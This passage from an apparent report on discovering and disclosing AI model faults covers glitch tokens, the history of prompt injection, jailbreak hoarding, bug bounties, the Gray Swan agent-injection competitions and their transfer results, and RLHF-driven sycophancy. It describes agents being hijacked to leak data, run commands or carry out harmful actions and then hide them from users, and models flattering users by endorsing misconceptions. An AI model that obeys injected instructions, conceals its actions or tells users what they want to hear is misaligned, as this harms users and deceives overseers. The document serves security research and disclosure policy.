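Their explanation was tentative. Many of the strings seemed to come from online shops, gaming logs and Reddit threads, which OpenAI might have used to build the vocabulary but left out of the training text. About 15 months later, Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) confirmed the main idea and turned the search into a procedure that anyone could run on an open-weight model. Both researchers worked at Cohere, which also develops language models.

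They first set aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce. Next they looked for embeddings that training had barely touched. In most models, a very short input embedding gives such a token away. Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and for these Land and Bartolo took the average embedding *u* of tokens known to be unused. They then calculated how far the embedding *e* of every other token pointed away from it:

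*distance* = 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (|*e*| |*u*|)

A distance near zero means that *e* and *u* point the same way, so the token is probably unused too. Finally, they tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make the model very likely to repeat an ordinary token. If the suspect token's probability stayed below 1% on all the prompts, they counted it as confirmed.

OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, has public training data, so Land and Bartolo could check their method against that data. Tokens that looked untrained were rare in it. Testing the whole vocabulary, which takes far longer, confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were already on the shortlist.

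All 24 open-weight models they listed had such tokens, which typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. Models with a borrowed vocabulary tended to have more of them.

| Model | Source of vocabulary | Confirmed, out of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (OpenAI) | Its own | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J (independent) | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX (independent) | Its own, built from the model's training data | 10 of 993 |
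| OLMo v1.7 (Allen Institute for AI) | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen and Stability AI's StableLM2 all extended or adapted the vocabulary that OpenAI had made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they inherited some of its glitch tokens. The causes of most other cross-model failures are uncertain.

Land and Bartolo couldn't see the embeddings of closed models, so they went back to asking the models to repeat suspect strings. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. GPT-4o had a new vocabulary with new glitch tokens, some of which seemed to come from Chinese advertisements. Several strings caused failures in Anthropic's Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3. The strings came from Claude 2's vocabulary, so Claude 3 may have had other glitch tokens.

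These models are now old, but GPT-4o's case suggests that developers need to repeat the check whenever they change a vocabulary. The check takes little compute, and Land and Bartolo recommend looking for untrained tokens after a small test run, before the expensive training begins.

### Prompt injection

A *prompt injection* is an instruction placed in material that a model reads, which the model follows as if its user had written it. Suppose a company's translation service sends a language model an instruction to translate, followed by the customer's text. If that text contains another instruction, the model may follow that one instead.

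Preamble, an AI security company, says it found prompt injection first. Its *5 Years of Defending AI* says that staff testing GPT-3 in early May 2022 discovered that a user's input could override every instruction they had set. According to *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability* (2022), also by Preamble, the company emailed OpenAI on 3 May, received a confirmation within 30 minutes and sent more examples the next day. It then kept the matter private.

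Around 12 September, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted his own demonstration on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a passage that contained a competing instruction, and it followed that instruction. He then tried longer instructions that warned the model about such tricks. Willison (2022), a British programmer with a widely read blog, wrote about the examples on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and named the attack "prompt injection".

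People started using the attack almost immediately. The Decoder reported that by 15 September, Twitter users had taken control of a GPT-3 bot meant to post cheerful replies about remote work and made it reveal its instructions. Preamble published its emails to OpenAI on 22 September. The next day, its researcher Jon Cefalu wrote in a comment under Schneier on Security's *prompt injection extraction attacks against ai systems* (2022) that he had discovered the flaw on 3 May. He said he was releasing the report because the attack was in the news and people were now using it.

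Preamble published this account only after the flaw had become famous, and it sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in being seen as first. But the account gives specific dates and reproduces correspondence. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group that December, also puts Cefalu's private report before Goodside's public one. Selvi may have relied on Preamble for this, however.

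If Preamble's dates are right, the disclosure delay was about 132 days, close to the 140 days in the case of ChatGPT's leaked training data. But nobody had agreed on a publication date for prompt injection, and the secrecy ended because someone else found the same flaw. Goodside also got much of the credit, and The Decoder described him as the first to become aware of the problem. The risk of losing credit this way gives people who work for recognition a reason to publish early.

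The private report had gone only to OpenAI, but the weakness isn't specific to OpenAI's models. Programmers had dealt with a similar problem in databases, called SQL injection, by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. On 16 September, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable defence against prompt injection.

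One person Inie and colleagues interviewed that winter had heard that the original form of the attack didn't work on Anthropic's model, and wondered whether prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022. The attacks were still a concern in October 2025, when OpenAI launched its Atlas browser. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the company had said too little about how it was addressing them. OpenAI's head of information security then discussed them in a long public post.

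In spring 2026, The Indian Express still listed a form of prompt injection among the ways to get past a model's safeguards. The consequences can also be worse than in 2022, when a hijacked Twitter bot could only post nonsense. A browser that acts for its user reads pages written by strangers and may be logged in to the user's accounts.

### Hoarding

According to The Indian Express, some people who find new jailbreaks keep them secret so they can use them before companies close the loophole. In coordinated disclosure, the finder also keeps a flaw from the public, but tells the company so it can fix the flaw before others exploit it.

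Shen and colleagues also found signs that groups hoard prompts. One cluster of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. On average, a cluster reached the websites 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. The people posting the slower cluster on Discord had asked others not to spread it to public platforms, where it would be easier to detect.

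A jailbreak may also keep working longer if it is kept out of public view, because a company can hardly block a prompt it has never seen. After OpenAI's fix in November 2023, three prompts from the smaller clusters still succeeded more than 80% of the time, and two of them came from Discord, though three prompts are too few to prove the point.

Money may be another reason not to share a jailbreak publicly. By late 2023, people were offering models packaged with jailbreaks as a service on websites, and such a service would lose its value if the jailbreak stopped working. Developers sometimes pay for jailbreaks, which gives finders a reason to report them privately.

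On 24 July 2026, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator reportedly claimed to have a method that worked on all leading models and said he was withholding it. The claim is unverified but could be true, because some methods do transfer widely. The Indian Express reported that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing their requests in elaborate verse. But "worked" might mean anything from succeeding every time on the most dangerous requests to occasionally producing something mildly forbidden.

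An independent tester could check a claim of a universal jailbreak without learning the method. The tester would choose the requests and the models, let the claimant enter the prompts in private, and confirm that the answers were real and useful. Without a test like this, outsiders can't tell whether the claim is true, and developers have no confirmed flaw to fix.

### What gets attention

Hobbyists share screenshots, so they favour failures that are obvious in a single image, such as an insult or a forbidden recipe. One screenshot can't show that a model gives slightly worse advice to one group of people, because nobody can see the difference without comparing hundreds of answers. The package names that models invent are also easy to miss, because each one looks like an ordinary line of code.

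Even a careful search can favor striking failures. Rumbelow and Watkins found 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 others that merely confused ChatGPT, and they concentrated on the ones that made a model stall, make something up or say something "insulting, sinister or bizarre". Several people in the interviews questioned whether the offensive outputs that attracted the most media coverage were the most harmful. They were more concerned about misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on products built around a model.

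One of them described a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories. He explained prompt injection to an acquaintance, who tried it on the site, and it began producing pictures of beheadings. Unlike a rude reply in a private chat, which affects only the person who asked for it, this fault could affect children who were using the site normally.

Hobbyists also concentrate on popular models. Nearly all the jailbreaks on FlowGPT were for ChatGPT, so few hobbyists would have looked for faults that existed only in a less popular model. A fault in ChatGPT would often seem specific to ChatGPT until someone tried the same jailbreak on another model.

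### Whether to publish

When a failure affects several companies, publishing it openly has an advantage over reporting it privately because it reaches all of them at once. Inie and colleagues note that the accounts and collections of a few prolific posters became a resource for the companies. Publication also lets others build on a finding. Shen and colleagues could measure transfer because people had posted their jailbreaks, and Land and Bartolo started from a forum post.

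A publicly posted jailbreak also reaches people who want to misuse the model. Jailbreaks need no programming, and one written for ChatGPT may work unchanged on its rivals. Fast publication doesn't guarantee a fast repair either, as the months between the first shared jailbreaks and OpenAI's broad fix suggest. Private reports have problems too. Shen and colleagues notified OpenAI, Zhipu, Databricks and LMSYS of their results, but only LMSYS had acknowledged the message by the time they submitted their paper. In spring 2026, the security company LayerX was still waiting for Anthropic to close a loophole it had reported weeks earlier, though closing it might also have stopped legitimate security testing.

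Whether publishing a fault does more good than harm depends on the fault. Publishing the glitch tokens did little damage, because most of them only made a chatbot behave oddly. Waiting for a fix before publishing prompt injection would have meant waiting indefinitely, while companies kept building products without knowing about the risk. One interviewee argued that people had to hear about the attack because there were some applications nobody should build until it was solved.

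The case for publishing is weakest for a jailbreak that reliably produces dangerous instructions. The exact wording does little to help users protect themselves, but an attacker can use it immediately. A hobbyist could keep most of the benefit of publishing by describing the type of weakness publicly and sending the wording only to the affected developers, but this requires testing several models and contacting each company separately. Posting a screenshot avoids that work and probably gets more attention.

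## Bug bounties and prize competitions

People who report a fault privately can sometimes get paid for it. Bug bounties pay for individual reports, while a prize competition runs for a fixed time and divides a pool of money among the people who do best at breaking the systems. Many companies hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to receive bounty reports and handle payments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run bounties that cover their AI products, but each pays only for faults in its own products, which is awkward when several companies' products share a fault.

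### How a bounty works

A company running a bug bounty first publishes a scope, which lists the products it wants people to test and the faults it will pay for. A finder tests a product within those rules and submits a report with steps for reproducing the fault. Staff then triage the report, checking whether it is in scope, whether someone has already reported the fault and how serious the fault is. Next, they try to reproduce it. If they can, the company decides on a reward and works on a fix.

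Under the May 2026 rules of Anthropic's security bounty, each report normally covers one vulnerability, and the company promises to acknowledge it within three business days. When several people report the same fault, only the first report that staff can fully reproduce earns a reward. Several faults with one underlying cause earn a single reward. Anthropic can close reports from AI tools or automated scanners that are false or purely theoretical. It offers safe harbour to people who follow the rules in good faith.

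Faults in language models are hard to reproduce because the same input can produce different outputs. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes cases in which staff couldn't reproduce a fault even from a well-written report with a clear video. A fault can vanish and come back as the company retunes a model. When staff fail to reproduce one, they can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the fault appears only about once in 100 tries. They would have a 63% chance of seeing a fault that rare in 100 tries, and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance.

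OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March, covers prompt injections that hijack an *agent*, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks such as browsing or sending email (OpenAI, 2026). An attack must work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold spares staff a lot of fruitless testing, but it excludes a fault that appears in 1% of uses, which would still occur 10,000 times in a million.

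In the first year of its generative AI bounty program, Google received over 140 reports and paid out more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to change something, close to the rate for Google's other bounties. By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 in total for faults in AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

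### What the companies pay for

Bounties open to anyone mostly exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for reports of hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of the company's confidential information and ways around account restrictions. OpenAI will also consider other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to the news aggregator Briefly (*OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*).

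In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (October 2025) announced a dedicated bounty for Google's AI products. SecurityWeek reports that it doesn't cover prompt injections, jailbreaks or "alignment issues", which Google regards as content problems and asks people to report by other means. An injection that led to a security breach might still qualify as a security fault. Rewards go up to $20,000, or $30,000 for outstanding reports, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

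In the first-year review, Google had explained why it left out jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters if only the first reporter gets paid. There may be infinitely many jailbreaks, so a complete fix may be impossible. Google planned instead to give selected researchers grants to study them.

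OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks only through programmes that people must apply to join. They pay mainly for *universal* jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests, and both concentrate on biological threats. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model protected by the same filters as its most advanced public model. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised its equivalent reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

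| Programme | Pays for | Covers jailbreaks? | Top reward | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of confidential information, account abuse | No | $7,500 | The launch announcement sets no terms |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Yes | $50,000 | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic security bounty | Faults in infrastructure and code | No | The policy gives no maximum | Yes, once Anthropic confirms in writing |
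| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Yes | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Google AI bounty | Security faults and abuse in AI products | No | $20,000, or $30,000 for outstanding reports | Yes, after reasonable notice |

Google describes its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". The two jailbreak bounties pay more but also require participants to keep their findings secret, at least by default. Secrecy is easier to justify for a method of extracting instructions for biological weapons than for most faults.

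### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to ValueTheMarkets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model*, outside bounty hunters had already spent over 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on the model on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

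Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as minor. The company tried the same tasks on other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Many of them could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

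If these accounts are right, the bounty hunters were looking for a different kind of fault from the one that took the model offline. A narrow bypass like Amazon's would probably not have earned a reward for a universal jailbreak. At the July relaunch, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, including narrow ones. It invited researchers to submit them for review but did not mention payment in its announcements.

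Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating these jailbreaks from 0 to 4, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could learn it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0 regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the software vulnerability Log4Shell would have been severe in December 2021 but would rate 0 now that every scanner detects it.

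Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense for judging the harm that one model adds, but it could understate a shared fault, because those tools include other companies' models. If a jailbreak got the same dangerous help from every leading model, each company could say that its own model added little, since attackers could get that help from a rival. Anthropic can raise a rating when the score seems too low, but the scale has no criterion for the number of companies affected.

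### Who pays for a shared fault

None of the programmes above pays more for a fault that rival models share. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on models from four companies could in principle collect four rewards, but only if all four run a bounty that covers it. She would have to apply to each company, demonstrate the jailbreak on each product and keep to each company's terms.

Bounty terms can prevent a finder from warning other companies. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty may not disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without the company's express consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Taken literally, this would stop someone from telling OpenAI about a jailbreak that also worked on ChatGPT. Anthropic's security bounty has much better rules. Finders are free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, and Anthropic promises never to try to restrict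 this. The company could add the same promise to its jailbreak bounty without making any jailbreak public.

The security bounty also covers some vulnerabilities that other organisations have to fix. If Anthropic coordinates the repair, the finder may get $100. By offering this, Anthropic acknowledges that a report can be useful beyond the company that receives it, but $100 is a poor incentive for work that might take weeks.

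0DIN, a bounty for generative AI that isn't limited to one developer's models, comes closest to filling the gap. It keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks that have worked before and tries them on every model, which is a direct way of finding shared faults. During Fable 5's suspension, it claimed that 11 of the jailbreaks worked on that model, but the count doesn't show how dangerous they were. 0DIN also can't make a developer fix what it finds.

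The lack of a common buyer also affects people who mainly want the faults fixed. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, published a post almost every day in August 2025 about weaknesses in AI coding assistants and other agents. He called the series the Month of AI Bugs. Again and again, he found that prompt injection could make an assistant leak data or run commands on a programmer's computer. He had to report the problem to each vendor separately, and their responses were very different:

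- Anthropic fixed a data leak in Claude Code in about two weeks.
- Microsoft fixed a fault in GitHub Copilot about six weeks after his report, having told him that it already knew about the problem.
- Cognition acknowledged his report on its assistant Devin in April, but he knew of no fix when he published more than 120 days later.
- Windsurf acknowledged a report at the end of May and then left his follow-up questions unanswered.

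Under a first-reporter rule, a finder who receives a reply like Microsoft's may get nothing for that product. Each vendor's fix protected only its own customers, although the assistants were vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

### Prize competitions

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge to test its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that its jailbreak bounty covers. Participants had to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour of effort, though most participants earned nothing. The challenge covered only Anthropic's defences, so it didn't test whether the winning methods worked on other companies' models.

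A competition can also test several companies' models at once and pay for successes from a common prize pool. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, held one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The competition's sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants attacked agents built on 22 models without knowing which model they were attacking. The agents had simulated tools and explicit rules. One acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants tried to make it reveal another patient's information.

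Automated judges assessed the attacks, and participants could appeal to human experts. Every model broke its rules at least once in every type of scenario. Indirect attacks, which plant instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks through the chat.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK institute, its US counterpart and several AI companies. It allowed only indirect attacks and set stricter criteria for success. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and then replied to the user without revealing it.

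| | 2025 competition | Successor, reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

A successful attack cost the organisers far less than the $50,000 that OpenAI offers for a universal jailbreak, but most of these attacks were much narrower. In the successor competition, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A real attacker should expect a lower success rate per attempt, because participants could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. All 13 models now have newer competitors, so the ranking matters less than what happened when the organisers tried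 each attack on the other models.

### How far the attacks transferred

After the 2025 competition, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With a single attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in close to 100% of them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which hadn't been in the competition.

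One attack template worked in many scenarios with only the request changed. It succeeded in 45% to 58% of them on three Google models, and in 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses, but attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on less robust ones from other companies.

Dziemian and colleagues measured this pattern more exactly by running 2,679 successful attacks on the competition's models and two others. Only 44 had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5, but these worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

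Participants may have contributed to the pattern by adapting methods from one model to another, and 44 attacks is a small sample, but the difference is large. A method that breaks the most robust model is more likely to be a problem for the whole industry than one that breaks the weakest. Companies that wanted to pay jointly for reports of shared faults could therefore offer the largest reward for breaking whichever of their models was hardest to break, then test the method on the rest.

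Attacks didn't always work when repeated on the same model either. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate was at least 50%, about the same as for several weaker models. Many real attacks might therefore succeed too rarely to meet OpenAI's threshold for a reward, even though a patient attacker could try again.

The competition was better at paying people for finding attacks than at telling everyone about them. Gray Swan gives each partner company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while the UK and US institutes receive the complete data. A company doesn't automatically get an attack that participants tried only on a closed rival, even if it would work on its own model. Gray Swan offers to test models against the full selection on request, which would reveal such a weakness without sharing the attack. It has published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen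 but failed on every closed model.

### Whether more searchers find more

A company that wants its bounty to turn up more bugs can try to keep its best finders searching or bring in new ones. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied this choice in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, using 35 public software bounties on HackerOne. The title refers to a programmers' saying that if enough people look at a program, someone will easily find any fault in it.

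Their model begins with a person who has found one bug. The chance that this person goes on to find a second is β, a number below 1. The chance of reaching a third is β × β, and so on. The number of bugs one person can expect to find is therefore

1 + β + β² + β³ + … = 1 / (1 − β)

If β were 0.6, the person would have a 60% chance of finding a second bug, 36% a third and 22% a fourth. The expected total would be 2.5, however long the search continued. A newcomer with different skills would start again from the first bug and could add up to 2.5 more, minus any bugs both people find.

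In the HackerOne data, the number of bugs rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers. Recruiting more people may have a smaller effect than this, because programmes with many bugs or high rewards probably attract more researchers. But the pattern fits the idea that each person uses the software differently and so finds different faults.

Discoveries fell over time, roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that pace, the rate would be about 40% of its week 1 level in week 10 and about 21% after a year. Some programmes differed, such as Twitter's, where the rate stayed almost constant. Bugs found later earned more on average, but not enough to make up for the smaller chance of finding one. With β at 0.6, each further bug would have to pay about 1.67 times as much as the last to keep the expected reward constant. Researchers therefore had good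 reason to move to newly launched programmes, and Maillart and colleagues advise platforms to organise these moves so that every programme keeps getting new people.

In the Gray Swan results, successes against each AI model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. This doesn't necessarily contradict the model above, because Dziemian and colleagues counted successful attacks rather than distinct bugs. They removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could reword a working attack and score again. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine AI models. A software bounty might have treated these as a single bug and paid one reward. The steady rise shows that the AI models stayed vulnerable, but it can't show whether participants were still finding new weaknesses.

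The case for recruiting new people probably does apply to AI models. All 63 of those attacks came from one participant, and three other widely effective templates also came from one person each. If those four people had not taken part, the competition might have missed all four templates. A fifth template came from nine people, so some ideas are common enough that losing one participant would make no difference.

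The limit on what one person finds is less certain to apply to jailbreaks. Once a programmer removes a software bug, nobody can report it again, but blocking one jailbreak may leave countless variants. Someone with a good method could keep producing successful attacks for months without discovering anything new. Paying once for each underlying cause, as Anthropic's security bounty does, would discourage that, but Google's experience suggests that staff often can't tell when two jailbreaks have the same cause.

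Gray Swan and the two government institutes have the data for a better test. They could group the competition's attacks by the weakness they exploit and count how many new weaknesses each participant found each week. They could also count how many of those weaknesses appeared in models from more than one company, which would show whether a few persistent experts or a steady supply of newcomers is better at finding shared weaknesses.

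## Reports from ordinary users

Most people use chatbots for help with things like emails or recipes and, unlike bounty hunters, run into failures by accident. They have no special access and nobody pays them, but together they have far more conversations than any developer could test.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose every conversation has the same probability *p* of showing a certain failure, and that conversations don't affect each other. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

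1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a hypothetical fault appears in one conversation in a million, a developer that tests 100,000 conversations has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it, and would need to test about three million for a 95% chance. If 800 million people each have 15 conversations with the chatbot every week, they have 12 billion conversations in total, and about 12,000 of those would show the fault. OpenAI's chief executive gave the figure of 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT in 2025, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, while the 15 conversations per user is a guess.

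Testing can therefore miss a failure that happens many times in use. If a developer sees no failures in *n* tests, the true failure rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the rate could be as high as 30 in a million, or 360,000 failures in 12 billion conversations a week.

The risk varies between real conversations. Suppose that only one phrasing in 100,000 triggers the fault, and that it does so 10% of the time. On average, the fault still appears in one conversation in a million. But a developer that runs 1,000 different prompts 100 times each has only about a 1% chance of finding it, because the prompts probably don't include the bad phrasing. A user who naturally writes that way would see the fault in one conversation in ten.

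Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, allow for this by giving each query its own probability of failure. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. If the probabilities for *n* queries are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure becomes

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The researchers don't just record whether a query failed. They estimate how likely it is to fail, for example by sampling many answers to it. A query that looks safe on the first try may turn out to fail once in 1,000. They then convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Among the riskiest queries, the share of queries above a given score follows a simple pattern:

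log(share) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

This is a straight line, so the researchers fit it to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. The difference between the riskiest query in 100 and the riskiest in 1,000 helps predict the riskiest in 100,000. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value.

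That could help a developer decide whether a model is ready for release. But Jones and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, mostly with queries that another model had written, and they assumed that later users would send similar queries. The method also needs a definition of the failure, so somebody still has to notice a new fault before the method can estimate how often it will turn up.

### From a failure to a discovery

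For user reports to reveal a fault, a user has to notice that something is wrong, tell somebody and be believed, and someone has to realise that scattered reports describe the same fault. Suppose 12,000 people a week encounter a fault. If one in ten noticed it, one in 100 of those reported it and half of the reports were believed, there would be six useful reports a week. These rates are invented, but even generous ones would remove most of the cases.

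Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, studied how users get through these steps. (This is a different Shen from the one who measured online jailbreaks.) They collected 15 cases in which people came across harmful behaviour in software they were using anyway, then investigated it or drew attention to it. They describe four phases: somebody notices a problem, tells others about it, tests explanations with them and, if the effort succeeds, gets the problem fixed.

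Researchers, hobbyists, bounty hunters and users all examined Twitter's photo cropping. In September 2020, a man tweeted a picture of a video call to show that Zoom had failed to recognise his colleague, who had darker skin. Twitter's preview cropped the colleague out, and did so again when he flipped the picture. Other users then tried their own pictures. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that the software might be responding to McConnell's red tie, so the user swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

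Users succeeded here partly because they brought pictures and concerns that the company's testers hadn't thought of. In another case that Shen and colleagues cite, a team spent months removing racial and gender bias from software that described images. The team learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

The same cropping software had another fault that got far less attention. In January 2019, a user noticed that Twitter had cropped a photo of two women and two men so that only the women's heads were cut off. Hardly anyone ran further tests, although the people who started the two investigations had similar numbers of followers. Shen and colleagues suggest several explanations for the difference in attention, including the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020, but don't settle on one.

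The attention a reported fault gets is a poor guide to whether it is real. From about 2011, business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's forums, and people eventually filed almost 700 lawsuits. The lawsuits failed, and nobody proved the bias. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that the site turned this into 2.5 out of 10. That fault was real and anyone could reproduce it, but it got little publicity. Booking.com gave guests no way to talk to each other, so they complained about the scores inside their hotel reviews. They also had less to lose than the business owners on Yelp.

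Each chatbot user sees only their own conversations and has to post them somewhere else before anyone can compare them. One picture was enough to reveal that Google's photo app had labelled a programmer's Black friends as gorillas. But a compliment from a chatbot looks harmless until someone discovers that the chatbot gives everybody the same one.

### How training rewards flattery

Sycophancy is one of these less obvious faults, and researchers described it well before it annoyed the public. They suspected that it came partly from tuning on human judgments after pretraining. In a common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the developer trains a separate preference model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this training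 can teach the assistant to agree with its users.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in a set of comparisons that Anthropic, their employer, had used for training. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic each answer was and whether it matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted this formula:

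P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much people care about that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices on pairs that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

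Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, and the two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues wrote answers to people who believed one of 266 common misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the facts above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher almost half the time. People who compared the answers without looking anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold these beliefs themselves, so flattery alone can't explain their mistakes,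 and the false answers probably persuaded some of them.

Training against this preference model increased some forms of sycophancy in Claude 2 and didn't remove others. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage began, so earlier stages of training must contribute too.

A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), examined three collections of human preferences and took account of whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. These results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback rewards flattery everywhere, since it seems to do so only in some situations and datasets.

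### Five assistants in 2023

Sharma and colleagues also measured sycophancy in five assistants: Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. They used four tests, each of which changed the user's apparent opinion but not the facts.

In the first test, the assistants commented on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem. All the assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

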